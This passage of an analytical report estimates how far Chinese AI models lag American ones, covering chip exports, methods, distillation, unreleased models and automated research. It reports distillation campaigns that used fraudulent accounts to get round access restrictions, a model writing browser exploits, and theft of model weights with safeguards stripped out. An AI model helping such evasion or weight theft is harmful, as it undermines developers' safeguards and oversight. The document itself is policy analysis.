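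If ByteDance and Tencent each received 100,000 H200s and could use them all, China's lag would shrink by about half a month. The three million H200s that the Council on Foreign Relations considered would shorten it by three and a half to five months, depending on whether China's starting total includes rented chips. Epoch AI notes that demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so Nvidia could probably use much of the same manufacturing capacity to make chips for other buyers. American revenue would therefore rise by less than the price of the chips sold to China.

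McGuire agrees that China depends on American technology, and thinks this is the reason to cut China off. He thinks Chinese developers are becoming more reliant on American computing power, since models like K3 are too large to run on anything but advanced chips in data centres. But dependence gives Washington leverage only if it can take the chips away. A chip Nvidia has sold to a Chinese company keeps working after a ban, while the owner of a rented one can switch off access the same day. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted rentals. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

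## How quickly do methods and model behaviour pass from American to Chinese developers?

A developer that cannot get more chips can still improve its models by adopting better training methods, including ones that rivals discovered, or by training on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation. DeepSeek released a reasoning model about four months after OpenAI first showed one. Distillation can start sooner, because a developer can begin collecting a new model's outputs the day it is released. An American official has called distillation the main reason Chinese models have come so close, but nobody has measured how much of the catch-up it explains.

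### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure progress in methods by how much less compute a model needs to reach a fixed score. If one model takes 10²⁴ operations to train and another, trained a year later, reaches the same score with a third as many, methods have improved threefold. Such pairs are rare, so researchers usually collect many models, estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute, and credit the rest to better methods.

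The older estimate of about threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the estimate's 95% interval as 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gave a range of two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study.

Some newer estimates are higher than the older one and some are lower. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues used an early version of Epoch's capability index and got a central estimate of sixfold a year. When they looked only at the models with the best methods, they got ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. Benchmark scores reflect advances that the older estimate missed, such as reasoning. They may also reflect distillation. A model trained on another model's outputs looks unusually efficient, because its recorded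 compute leaves out the compute used to train that other model.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with old and new methods, changing one component at a time. Most changes saved less than half the compute. All the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain in compute efficiency, whereas the older estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

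Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. A Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of an LSTM, the design it replaced, to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder level. Extrapolated to the compute used in 2023, the gain from switching is 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data multiplies that gain by 3.7, and all other changes multiply it by 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

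The extrapolation is long, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and Kimi K3 has almost 100,000 times as many. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models.

If it is right, developers with less compute get less out of new methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version, in which capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

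where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. Suppose the leader has *T* = 10, the follower has *T* = 1, and *A* rises from 1 to 10. The leader's capability goes from 10 to 100 and the follower's stays at 1. But the same paper offers another explanation for the finding. Developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up and looked for methods that worked there. Chinese laboratories have good reason to look for the other kind.

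The estimated lag depends on how fast methods improve. With a sevenfold gap in compute that grows 3.3-fold a year in both countries, the compute-to-time formula gives a lag of ten months if methods improve threefold a year, eight months if sixfold and twelve if 2.1-fold. If better methods gave no gain at a fixed amount of compute, the lag would be about 20 months. Testers mostly measured four to eight months in 2026, so Chinese developers are presumably getting a good deal more out of each chip every year, whatever the source of the gains.

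### Why faster progress need not close the gap

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how old capabilities can spread quickly while the leader stays ahead. In their model, a developer that spends *i* dollars on compute gets performance

*p* = *f*(*i*),

and *f* rises every year as chips get cheaper and methods improve. This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more every year, and the largest budgets still buy the most.

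Suppose the leader spends ten times as much as the follower, neither budget changes, and efficiency triples every year. The follower can afford today's best model after 25 months, when efficiency has risen tenfold. By then the leader can afford a model with ten times today's effective compute. If efficiency rose sixfold a year instead, the follower would need only 15 months, but the leader would advance just as far in that time. Faster efficiency gains therefore shorten the lag in months without reducing the leader's tenfold advantage in effective compute.

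A performance ceiling changes this, because once the best models answer nearly every question in some field correctly, the leader has little room to improve and followers catch up. Two other changes help the leader: large companies have increased their spending faster than small ones, and they have stopped publishing their best methods. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that methods would then spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and staff who changed employers.

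### How methods travel

Developers still learn a good deal about methods from published papers, partly because Chinese laboratories and universities publish so much. Nathan Lambert traces one example in Interconnects. In late 2024, researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, which let a model keep track of long texts with less computation. Moonshot developed and published a related design, which was part of Kimi K3 by July 2026. Alibaba uses a similar design. Moonshot credits this and other changes with making K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as that of Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. That gain is close to the older estimate of how fast methods improve.

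Developers can learn more from an open-weight model than from a paper, because anyone can inspect the model's design, run it and train it further. Researchers who move between the two countries also bring unpublished knowledge with them, but they move in both directions, and Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay.

Rivals can also learn that an approach works just from seeing a product succeed. They can then put their effort into the same approach without fearing that it will fail. Epoch gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, with limited public information.

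### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models spread in much the same way. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers) to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of the model's reasoning from users and did not publish the details of its training method. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, along with the model's weights and an account of its training.

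DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, before o1 came out. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each question and learns from those that beat the group's average, which removes the need to train a second model to judge the answers. o1 then showed that this kind of training was worth a large investment. According to Epoch, several other laboratories also followed within months, sometimes with several times less compute.

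Some developers also learned from o1's outputs. In November 2024, two months after the preview, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers and using them to build training data for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports this example and later ones. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking the reasoning that o1 was meant to hide. If it did, both copying and DeepSeek's own methods contributed to R1, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

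The method travelled faster than the performance, which by SemiAnalysis's count took open models eight and a half months to match.

Methods also pass from Chinese to American developers. Any American laboratory can use GRPO or DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it processes and generates text. Closed laboratories seldom reveal which methods they use, so it is hard to know how much they have borrowed, but Epoch doubts that copying helps the follower much more than the leader. OpenAI can read everything that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish, but discloses little of its own work.

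### What distillation copies

Distillation, by contrast, clearly helps the weaker side more. In the original, technical sense, a student model learns to match the probabilities that its teacher assigns to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models do not reveal those probabilities, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Rivals can instead train on the stronger model's finished answers, or use it to grade their own model's answers or write practice tasks.

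DeepSeek's own experiments show how much a student can learn this way. It used R1's outputs to train smaller Qwen models. Epoch collected the results on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and a set of hard science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
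| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but lost more than half of it on the other two tests. Someone who looked only at MATH would badly overestimate how much of the teacher's ability the student had acquired.

In a controlled test, *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model from Meta, with three billion parameters, either on questions and final answers alone or on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. On school mathematics problems, training on final answers raised the model's score from 0.8% to 3.4%, and training on worked solutions raised it to between 52% and 55%. On the harder MATH problems, final answers gave 11% and worked solutions gave 12% to 16%. The worked solutions therefore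 added about 50 points on the easier problems but only one to five on the harder ones. However, the model was nearly a thousand times smaller than Kimi K3, and a large model could probably learn more from worked solutions.

A student model also has to learn from its own mistakes, because on long tasks it will get into situations its teacher never faced. In reinforcement learning it practises on those situations and learns to recover from errors. Lambert points out that the model must generate this practice itself, and that generating it takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. A developer that uses distillation therefore still needs chips and good training software. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that a distilled model can come close to its teacher's benchmark scores without becoming as good at recovering from errors.

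### The allegations and the replies

American companies' terms of service restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Distillation is legal and common, and American laboratories use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over covert, large-scale distillation of a rival's models.

In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it published larger numbers, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists:

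| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

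Anthropic attributes the exchanges mainly from its own records, with some corroboration from other companies. The periods differ too much to rank the laboratories fairly.

OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation in September. Google has made similar accusations, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. A September advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies and listed Google's Gemini among their targets.

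In a memorandum on 23 April 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns and promised to help American companies identify them, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). He conceded that the copied models lack the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill to create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

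China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder", as quoted by Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. By September Beijing was threatening countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

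The Chinese replies mostly defend the technique, which Anthropic also calls legitimate when developers use it properly. They do not offer another explanation for the fraudulent accounts.

### The evidence on Kimi K3

In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. McGuire points out that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and that its style resembles Fable's. Both are consistent with distillation, but K3's use of the name is weak evidence on its own, because the public web contains a lot of text that Claude wrote. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation that involved its Fable or Mythos-class models.

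Fable came out 37 days before K3, and Anthropic shut off access to it for part of that time, so Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs only in the last stages of K3's training. Older Claude models had been available for much longer, and by Anthropic's count Moonshot had been using them heavily.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* counts K3's weak results at hacking as further support for the accusation, since Claude refuses most such requests. But in September Anthropic warned that a later Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, rivalled Mythos in hacking. If so, a Chinese laboratory matched Mythos Preview in that one field in under six months, which distillation would not easily explain, because safeguards were meant to keep such answers from most users.

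Lambert thinks distillation contributed to K3 only "to a relatively small degree", if at all. He sees K3 as the work of a company that is good at the same things as OpenAI and Anthropic, from data to model design.

### Why nobody knows distillation's share

Measuring how much distillation contributed to K3 would require training a second K3 with the same chips and staff but without any outputs from American models. No laboratory has published such a comparison at that scale. The American official quoted by Reuters called distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither the official nor these two people gave a calculation to support their assessment.

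The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer's models gain from them. Lambert thought that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, while the totals for Moonshot and MiniMax could make a real difference. But he also notes that a teacher model's outputs sometimes make a student model worse, for reasons that researchers struggle to predict. The laboratories with the most exchanges also don't have the best models. Lambert's ranking of July 2026 put Moonshot third in the world, Z.ai fifth and Alibaba eighth, and MiniMax was not among the eight he listed. Alibaba's exchanges may still improve its later models, since many came too late for the ones he was ranking.

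scaling01 looked for a trace of distillation in the timing. Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, which is odd for developers with less compute. Distillation could be the reason, but so could luck, the relative ease of catching up, or training aimed at the skills that the index tests.

### If distillation stopped

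How much the lag would grow without distillation depends on how much compute distillation saves. With the same growth rates as before, the lag would grow by 3.6 months if distillation reduces the compute needed twofold, by about eight months if fivefold, and by twelve if tenfold. Tarun Chhabra's figures at Aspen imply three to twelve months, which would require a reduction of 1.8-fold to tenfold. Epoch doubts that the reduction is as much as tenfold, so the upper end of that range looks too high. If the reduction is twofold, K3, which is four to six months behind, would have been roughly eight to ten months behind without distillation.

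The lag would not grow that much at once, because developers would keep the answers they had already collected. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly. Developers could also learn from open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

Safeguards that prevent most distillation might still change little. In October Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. A 99% cut would reduce Moonshot's 23 million exchanges to 230,000. If each contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumed for the February figures, that would still be 2.3 to 5.8 billion tokens. About 4 billion were enough to distil R1, according to Epoch. Teaching a model many kinds of work would take more, but a developer could try other companies' models if only Anthropic's were well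 protected.

McGuire does not expect the United States to stop distillation completely. He would restrict the chips that Chinese developers need for the rest of the training. Lambert describes distillation as a way for a laboratory with too few chips to buy more compute. If so, limits on distillation and on chips would reinforce each other, because a laboratory that lost access to American outputs would have to use its own chips to generate more of its training data.

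### If someone stole methods or weights

If a rival's training methods now reach a follower six months late, stealing every one on the day of its discovery would shorten the follower's lag by only about three months, according to the compute-to-time formula. The follower would still have to train a model with fewer chips than its rival.

A country that stole the weights of the best American model on its release day would have that model's capabilities as soon as it could run the copy, however far behind it had been the day before. It could also remove the safeguards and distil the model in the original sense, by training another model on the output probabilities that the seller hides. Copying the weights is not physically hard, since a trillion parameters take up one or two terabytes and fit on a single drive.

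A 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights described five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that withstands the most capable states. RAND judged that reaching the highest level would take years of work and probably government help. Pilz and colleagues also say rival states might try to steal weights. Estimates of the lead in months depend on the assumption, usually unstated, that no such attempt succeeds.

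The thief would still be short of chips, so it could serve fewer users and run fewer experiments than the owner. It would also lack the data and software that produced the model. If it could not build a successor, its copy would fall a month further behind American models every month, and after half a year the lag would be about what it was in the summer of 2026.

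## Do unreleased models and automated research make the real lead longer?

Most published estimates measure the lag between release dates, but laboratories have their models before they release them. If American laboratories wait longer than Chinese laboratories to release a finished model, their lead is longer in finished models than in released ones. In 2026 the difference was probably about a month. Unreleased models could also add to the lead indirectly, because laboratories now use their best models to do AI research. That effect could become much larger, though it may widen the gap in capability without adding many months to the lag.

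### Why release dates mislead

American laboratories may delay releasing a model because they are testing it for dangerous abilities, because very large models are expensive to serve, or because the government may object, as it did in June 2026 when it placed export controls on two Anthropic models. In July, scaling01 argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because the law on models that could help with hacking or weapons was uncertain. scaling01 presumed that GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 had finished training by then. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), so if scaling01 was right, OpenAI had the model for about two months before releasing it.

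There is little direct evidence of how soon Chinese laboratories release a model after finishing it. Commentators often assume it takes only weeks, and the laboratories have good reason to hurry, since a model that starts out behind quickly loses its appeal. One recent case suggests that they wait too. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying developers on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Before publishing the weights, it measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Tests of the published model's hacking ability will therefore underestimate what Moonshot can build.

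### The case of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best-documented example of a long wait between internal use and public release. Anthropic's staff had the model, or an earlier version of it, from 24 February 2026, and selected partners got it 42 days later, on 7 April. The general public got Fable 5, a model of similar ability, on 9 June, 105 days after staff first had access to Mythos Preview. But OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored within a point of Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on 23 April, so the public frontier was about two months behind what Anthropic had internally.

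Adding those two months to the measured lag of a Chinese model would be wrong. Kimi K3's backward-looking lag depends on when an American laboratory first had a model as good as K3, and Mythos Preview was well above that level. The first released model to pass K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, on 5 March. Counting Mythos Preview from 24 February makes the American date only nine days earlier.

OpenAI presumably had GPT-5.4 Pro for some time before releasing it, too. If it waited as long as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the American date moves back to 22 January, and K3's lag at release grows from 4.4 months to 5.8. If Moonshot also had K3 for a month before releasing it, the lag drops to 4.8 months. So a plausible correction for unreleased models is small, and it depends as much on Moonshot's delay as on OpenAI's.

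The unreleased model matters more for the forward-looking lag. Anthropic scored Mythos Preview only on its own version of the ECI, and scaling01 converted that score to about 161 on Epoch's scale, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. The trend line through the best Chinese models is projected to reach 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after the limited release. The lag is a little over twelve months if counted from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff had the model. Uncertainty in the Chinese trend alone could put the projected date anywhere from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027.

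By early December 2026, whether a Chinese model had already matched Mythos Preview depended on the test.

Kimi K3.1 Pro probably does not match Mythos Preview on general capability, though it is close. Epoch's scores of 1 September predate K3.1 Pro, and the best Chinese model in them was still K3. If K3.1 Pro improved on K3 at the 13.8 points a year that scaling01 measured for Moonshot, it gained 3.7 points. Adding that gain to K3's preliminary July score of 155.5 leaves K3.1 Pro almost two points short of the estimate for Mythos Preview. Using K3's September score of 157.3 instead gives 161, about equal to that estimate. But Fable 5's score had also risen by more than two points since July, so the estimate for Mythos Preview would probably have risen too.

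The Chinese model K3.1 Pro may have matched Mythos Preview on office work and programming in October. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, which Willison notes put it ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53. Epoch's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that those two models scored 164 and 166 on the ECI, both above the estimate for Mythos Preview. If the Artificial Analysis index is a fair guide, China needed about six and a half months to match Mythos Preview, rather than eleven.

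But that result did not hold when the index changed. 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that no Chinese model was in the top ten of a new version on 8 December. The new version gives 60% of its weight to non-public questions and 55% to complex agent tasks. MiniMax-M4, the best Chinese model, scored 47, and the leader scored 65.

Mythos Preview first stood out in hacking, and Anthropic itself warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled it there. Epoch's researchers later had GLM-5.3 attack the Firefox browser. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that it built working exploits for six recent versions at about $1,000 each but failed against Chrome. GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that had not yet reached users, and a fix shows where the flaw is. Finding unknown flaws, as Mythos Preview did for Firefox's makers, is harder, so the experiment supports Anthropic's warning but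 does not prove it.

March 2027 may therefore be slightly late for general capability, and it looks too late for some kinds of work. By then, matching Mythos Preview will be a poor measure of the distance to the frontier, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November with an ECI score of 174, about 13 points higher. The best Chinese score rose by 15.4 points in the year before K3's release. At that rate, a Chinese model would reach 174 around the middle of August 2027, nine months after Fable 5.2's release.

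### Points and months

A gap in points shows how much better one model is than another. A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader has been improving. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared in September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterwards. A gap of 7 points was therefore worth 14 months under the old trend and is worth 6 under the new one. (An earlier analysis by Epoch AI also found that progress had nearly doubled in speed, but put the change in April 2024.)

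In theory, the 7 points represent the same difference in capability in both periods. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the scale is linear, and 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of a model's time horizon when the index was launched. METR, a testing organisation, defines the time horizon as the length of the tasks, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. At that rate, a model 7 points ahead could handle tasks about 2.6 times as long.

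A large gap in points can be a misleading guide to the lead in months. Fable 5.2 scores 174, which is 18.5 points above K3's preliminary score of 155.5. At 14 points a year, that is almost 16 months of progress. But the American frontier passed K3's level on 5 March, only nine months before early December.

With K3's September score of 157.3, the gap shrinks to 16.7 points, or 14 months at the trend rate, but the lag stays at nine months. The table repeats the comparison for two earlier dates, the day before the release that ended the longest lag since 2023 (14 months, by Epoch AI's estimate) and the day K3 came out.

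| Date | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap in points | Gap divided by the trend rate | Lag by release dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2024 | 127.6 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 117.0 (Yi-34B) | 10.6 | 21 months | 14 months |
| 16 July 2026 | 162.5 (Fable 5) | 157.3 (Kimi K3) | 5.2 | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 5 December 2026 | 174 (Fable 5.2) | 157.3 (Kimi K3) | 16.7 | 14 months | 9 months |

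In July the two methods agreed because the American frontier had been rising at about its usual rate. From March to November it rose at almost 23 points a year, so dividing the gap by 14 points a year overstates the lag. By December the gap in points was much larger than in May 2024, although the lag was five months shorter.

The gap in points can also jump in a day. On 8 November the best American score was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. The next day Fable 5.2 raised it by five points, or about four months of progress at the trend rate, while the lag in months grew by only one day.

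The last row of the table is the least certain. If K3.1 Pro or MiniMax-M4 scores well above K3, both the gap and the lag will shrink. Epoch also revises its scores. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 at first to 169 by November, a difference of two and a half months at the trend rate. In between, Epoch changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, warned that the results also depend on how Epoch handles perfect benchmark scores. The ECI's S-shaped curve never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch has to replace a perfect score with a value slightly below 100%. The choice of value is most likely to matter for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores.

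The gap in points and the lag in months grow at different rates on other indexes too. When K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, it was three points behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. Opus 5.5 had come out in September, so the lag was three to eight weeks. By 4 December the gap to the best closed models was 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap in points had almost quadrupled, but the lag had grown by only six weeks.

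### How automated research could compound a lead

If AI models can do AI research, the country with the best models should improve them fastest, and its lead should reinforce itself. Laboratories have begun using models this way. Anthropic said in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic estimates, using ratings by its models, that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. 虎嗅网 cites these research figures and adds that AI agents now do 5.7 working days of work per day for the average OpenAI researcher, up from half a day.

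None of these figures measures the speed of research. An engineer who produces 45 times as much code does not make 45 times as much progress. As a rough estimate, if the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A laboratory that had sole use of such a model for six weeks would gain about two extra weeks of progress, or less if its previous models had already sped up its research.

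The usual models of a software feedback loop ask what happens when AI does all the research. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI methods lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Improvements also get harder to find, so suppose that each doubling takes *h* times as much work as the one before. With twice the researchers and *h* times the work, the next doubling takes *h*/2 times as long. If *h* is less than 2, progress keeps accelerating without any new chips. If *h* is more than 2, it slows down. (Economists often express this as *r*, the number of times methods improve twofold when research effort doubles. In this simple version, *r* is greater than 1 exactly when *h* is less than 2.)

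The models differ mainly in how they treat experiments. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and adding researchers without adding chips leaves fewer chips for each. If doubling the number of researchers yields only 1.4 times as much research, the next doubling takes *h*/1.4 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Extra work per doubling (*h*) | First three doublings if twice the researchers do twice the research | If they do 1.4 times as much |
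|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 6, 3.9 and 2.5 months | 6, 5.5 and 5.1 months |
| 1.5 | 6, 4.5 and 3.4 months | 6, 6.4 and 6.8 months |
| 2.5 | 6, 7.5 and 9.4 months | 6, 10.6 and 18.8 months |

If *h* is 1.5, a shortage of chips for experiments is enough to turn an explosion into a slowdown. Nobody has measured either number well enough to know which case applies.

Even if better models speed up AI research, the lead in months need not grow. If a laboratory's speed depends only on how good its own models are, a follower six months behind will speed up as the leader did, six months later, and stay six months behind. The gap in capability will still grow. If the frontier speeds up from 14 points a year to 28, a six-month lag will mean a gap of 14 points instead of 7.

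The lag grows only if the follower advances more slowly than the leader did at the same level. The compounding argument is strongest on this point, because China has plenty of skilled people but perhaps a seventh of America's computing power. Talent can make up for some of that shortage while people do most of the research, but once AI does it, the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on its chips. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate that a leading American laboratory has the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's total.

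Chinese models may also need more computing power for the same work. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model generated 150 million tokens on the index's tasks, against a median of 87 million for comparable models. On the December version of the index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. Prices include profit margins, so they are an imperfect measure of computing power, but a laboratory that pays five times as much per task can do only a fifth as much research on the same budget.

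### What works against compounding

The strongest current models do not yet work as well as good employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. If people have to check and correct most of what the models produce, the time this takes limits the speed of research, however fast the models write.

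The need to run experiments also limits how much automated research can speed up progress. Experiments already take up most of the computing power that AI laboratories buy, and writing the code faster with Claude does not shorten a long training run. In October Elliot Stewart of Epoch noted that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding was rising fast, and chips that run coding agents cannot run experiments at the same time. A shortage of chips for experiments weakens the case for an explosion in AI progress, but it would hurt Chinese laboratories more than American ones, so it does not weaken the case for an American advantage.

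Followers can also use AI for research. A laboratory six months behind has models as good as the ones the leader was using six months ago, and for some research tasks it has better ones. scaling01 found that K3 matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run a model efficiently. Researchers need kernels for almost every new design they test, so Moonshot can use K3 to help improve its successor. Chinese researchers can also use American models where they can get access.

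How fast new methods leak probably matters more than any of this. The table uses the compute-to-time formula to give a rough idea of the effect. It assumes that American developers have seven times as much computing power as Chinese ones and that computing power grows 3.3-fold a year in both countries. Methods improve either threefold a year, as in the older estimate, or 27-fold a year, which equals three years of progress at the older rate.

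| Improvement in methods per year | Delay before China gets them | Lag | Gap in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6 months | 13 months | 12-fold |
| 27-fold | none | 5 months | 7-fold |
| 27-fold | 6 months | 10 months | 36-fold |
| 27-fold | 12 months | 14 months | 189-fold |

The formula overstated the lag for real models, so the comparison between rows is more useful than the numbers themselves. If methods still leak after six months, tripling the speed of research shortens the lag from 13 months to 10 but triples the gap in effective compute. To hold the lag at 13 months, American laboratories would have to keep new methods secret for almost 11 months instead of six.

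Unreleased models and automated research might make the real lead longer. When an AI agent finds a method inside a company, fewer people know about it, and the company need never publish it. A laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research also gives rivals nothing to distil and no product to imitate. Withholding models and automating research would then reinforce each other. But rivals could still learn the secrets by hiring staff or through a single act of espionage.

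Some evidence suggests that research has sped up. On Epoch's trend, a new record in early November would have scored about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range, about five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues thought AI's help with research could be speeding up progress but pointed out that this was a single score. GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Larger models or more computing power could still have produced the jump without automated research.

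K3.1 Pro is a reason not to assume that the rest of the year will go the same way. 佘 writes that Chinese models had been quiet for more than two months before its release, and many people in China wondered whether their laboratories had fallen behind for good. Artificial Analysis then expected K3.1 Pro alone to cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3 once Moonshot published the weights. Anyone who measured the gap in mid-October could have mistaken an ordinary wait between releases for the start of a compounding lead.

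### What outsiders can know about internal models

Outsiders usually learn about internal models after the fact. Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview gave the date when staff first had access, but scaling01 could not tell whether the staff were using the version that Anthropic later tested and released. Launch posts can also reveal what a company removed from a model, as Moonshot's did for K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. An analyst can use such records to work out, months later, how long a company held one model back. That is too late for anyone who needs to know today's lead, for example to decide whether a laboratory has time to pause for safety work.

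Computing power sets a loose limit on what a laboratory could be hiding. Satellite images and chip counts can show whether it has enough chips for a very large training run, but not whether it has started one or whether the run succeeded. They also can't show how much of its research the laboratory has handed over to AI. Outsiders depend on laboratories' own figures for that, and Chinese laboratories have published fewer.

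This makes it easy to exaggerate the lead by accident, for example by dating Mythos Preview from February but a future Chinese equivalent from its public release. When the internal date is missing for one side, using release dates for both is better, with a month or two of error allowed in either direction.

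## Does a lead in models give a military or economic lead?

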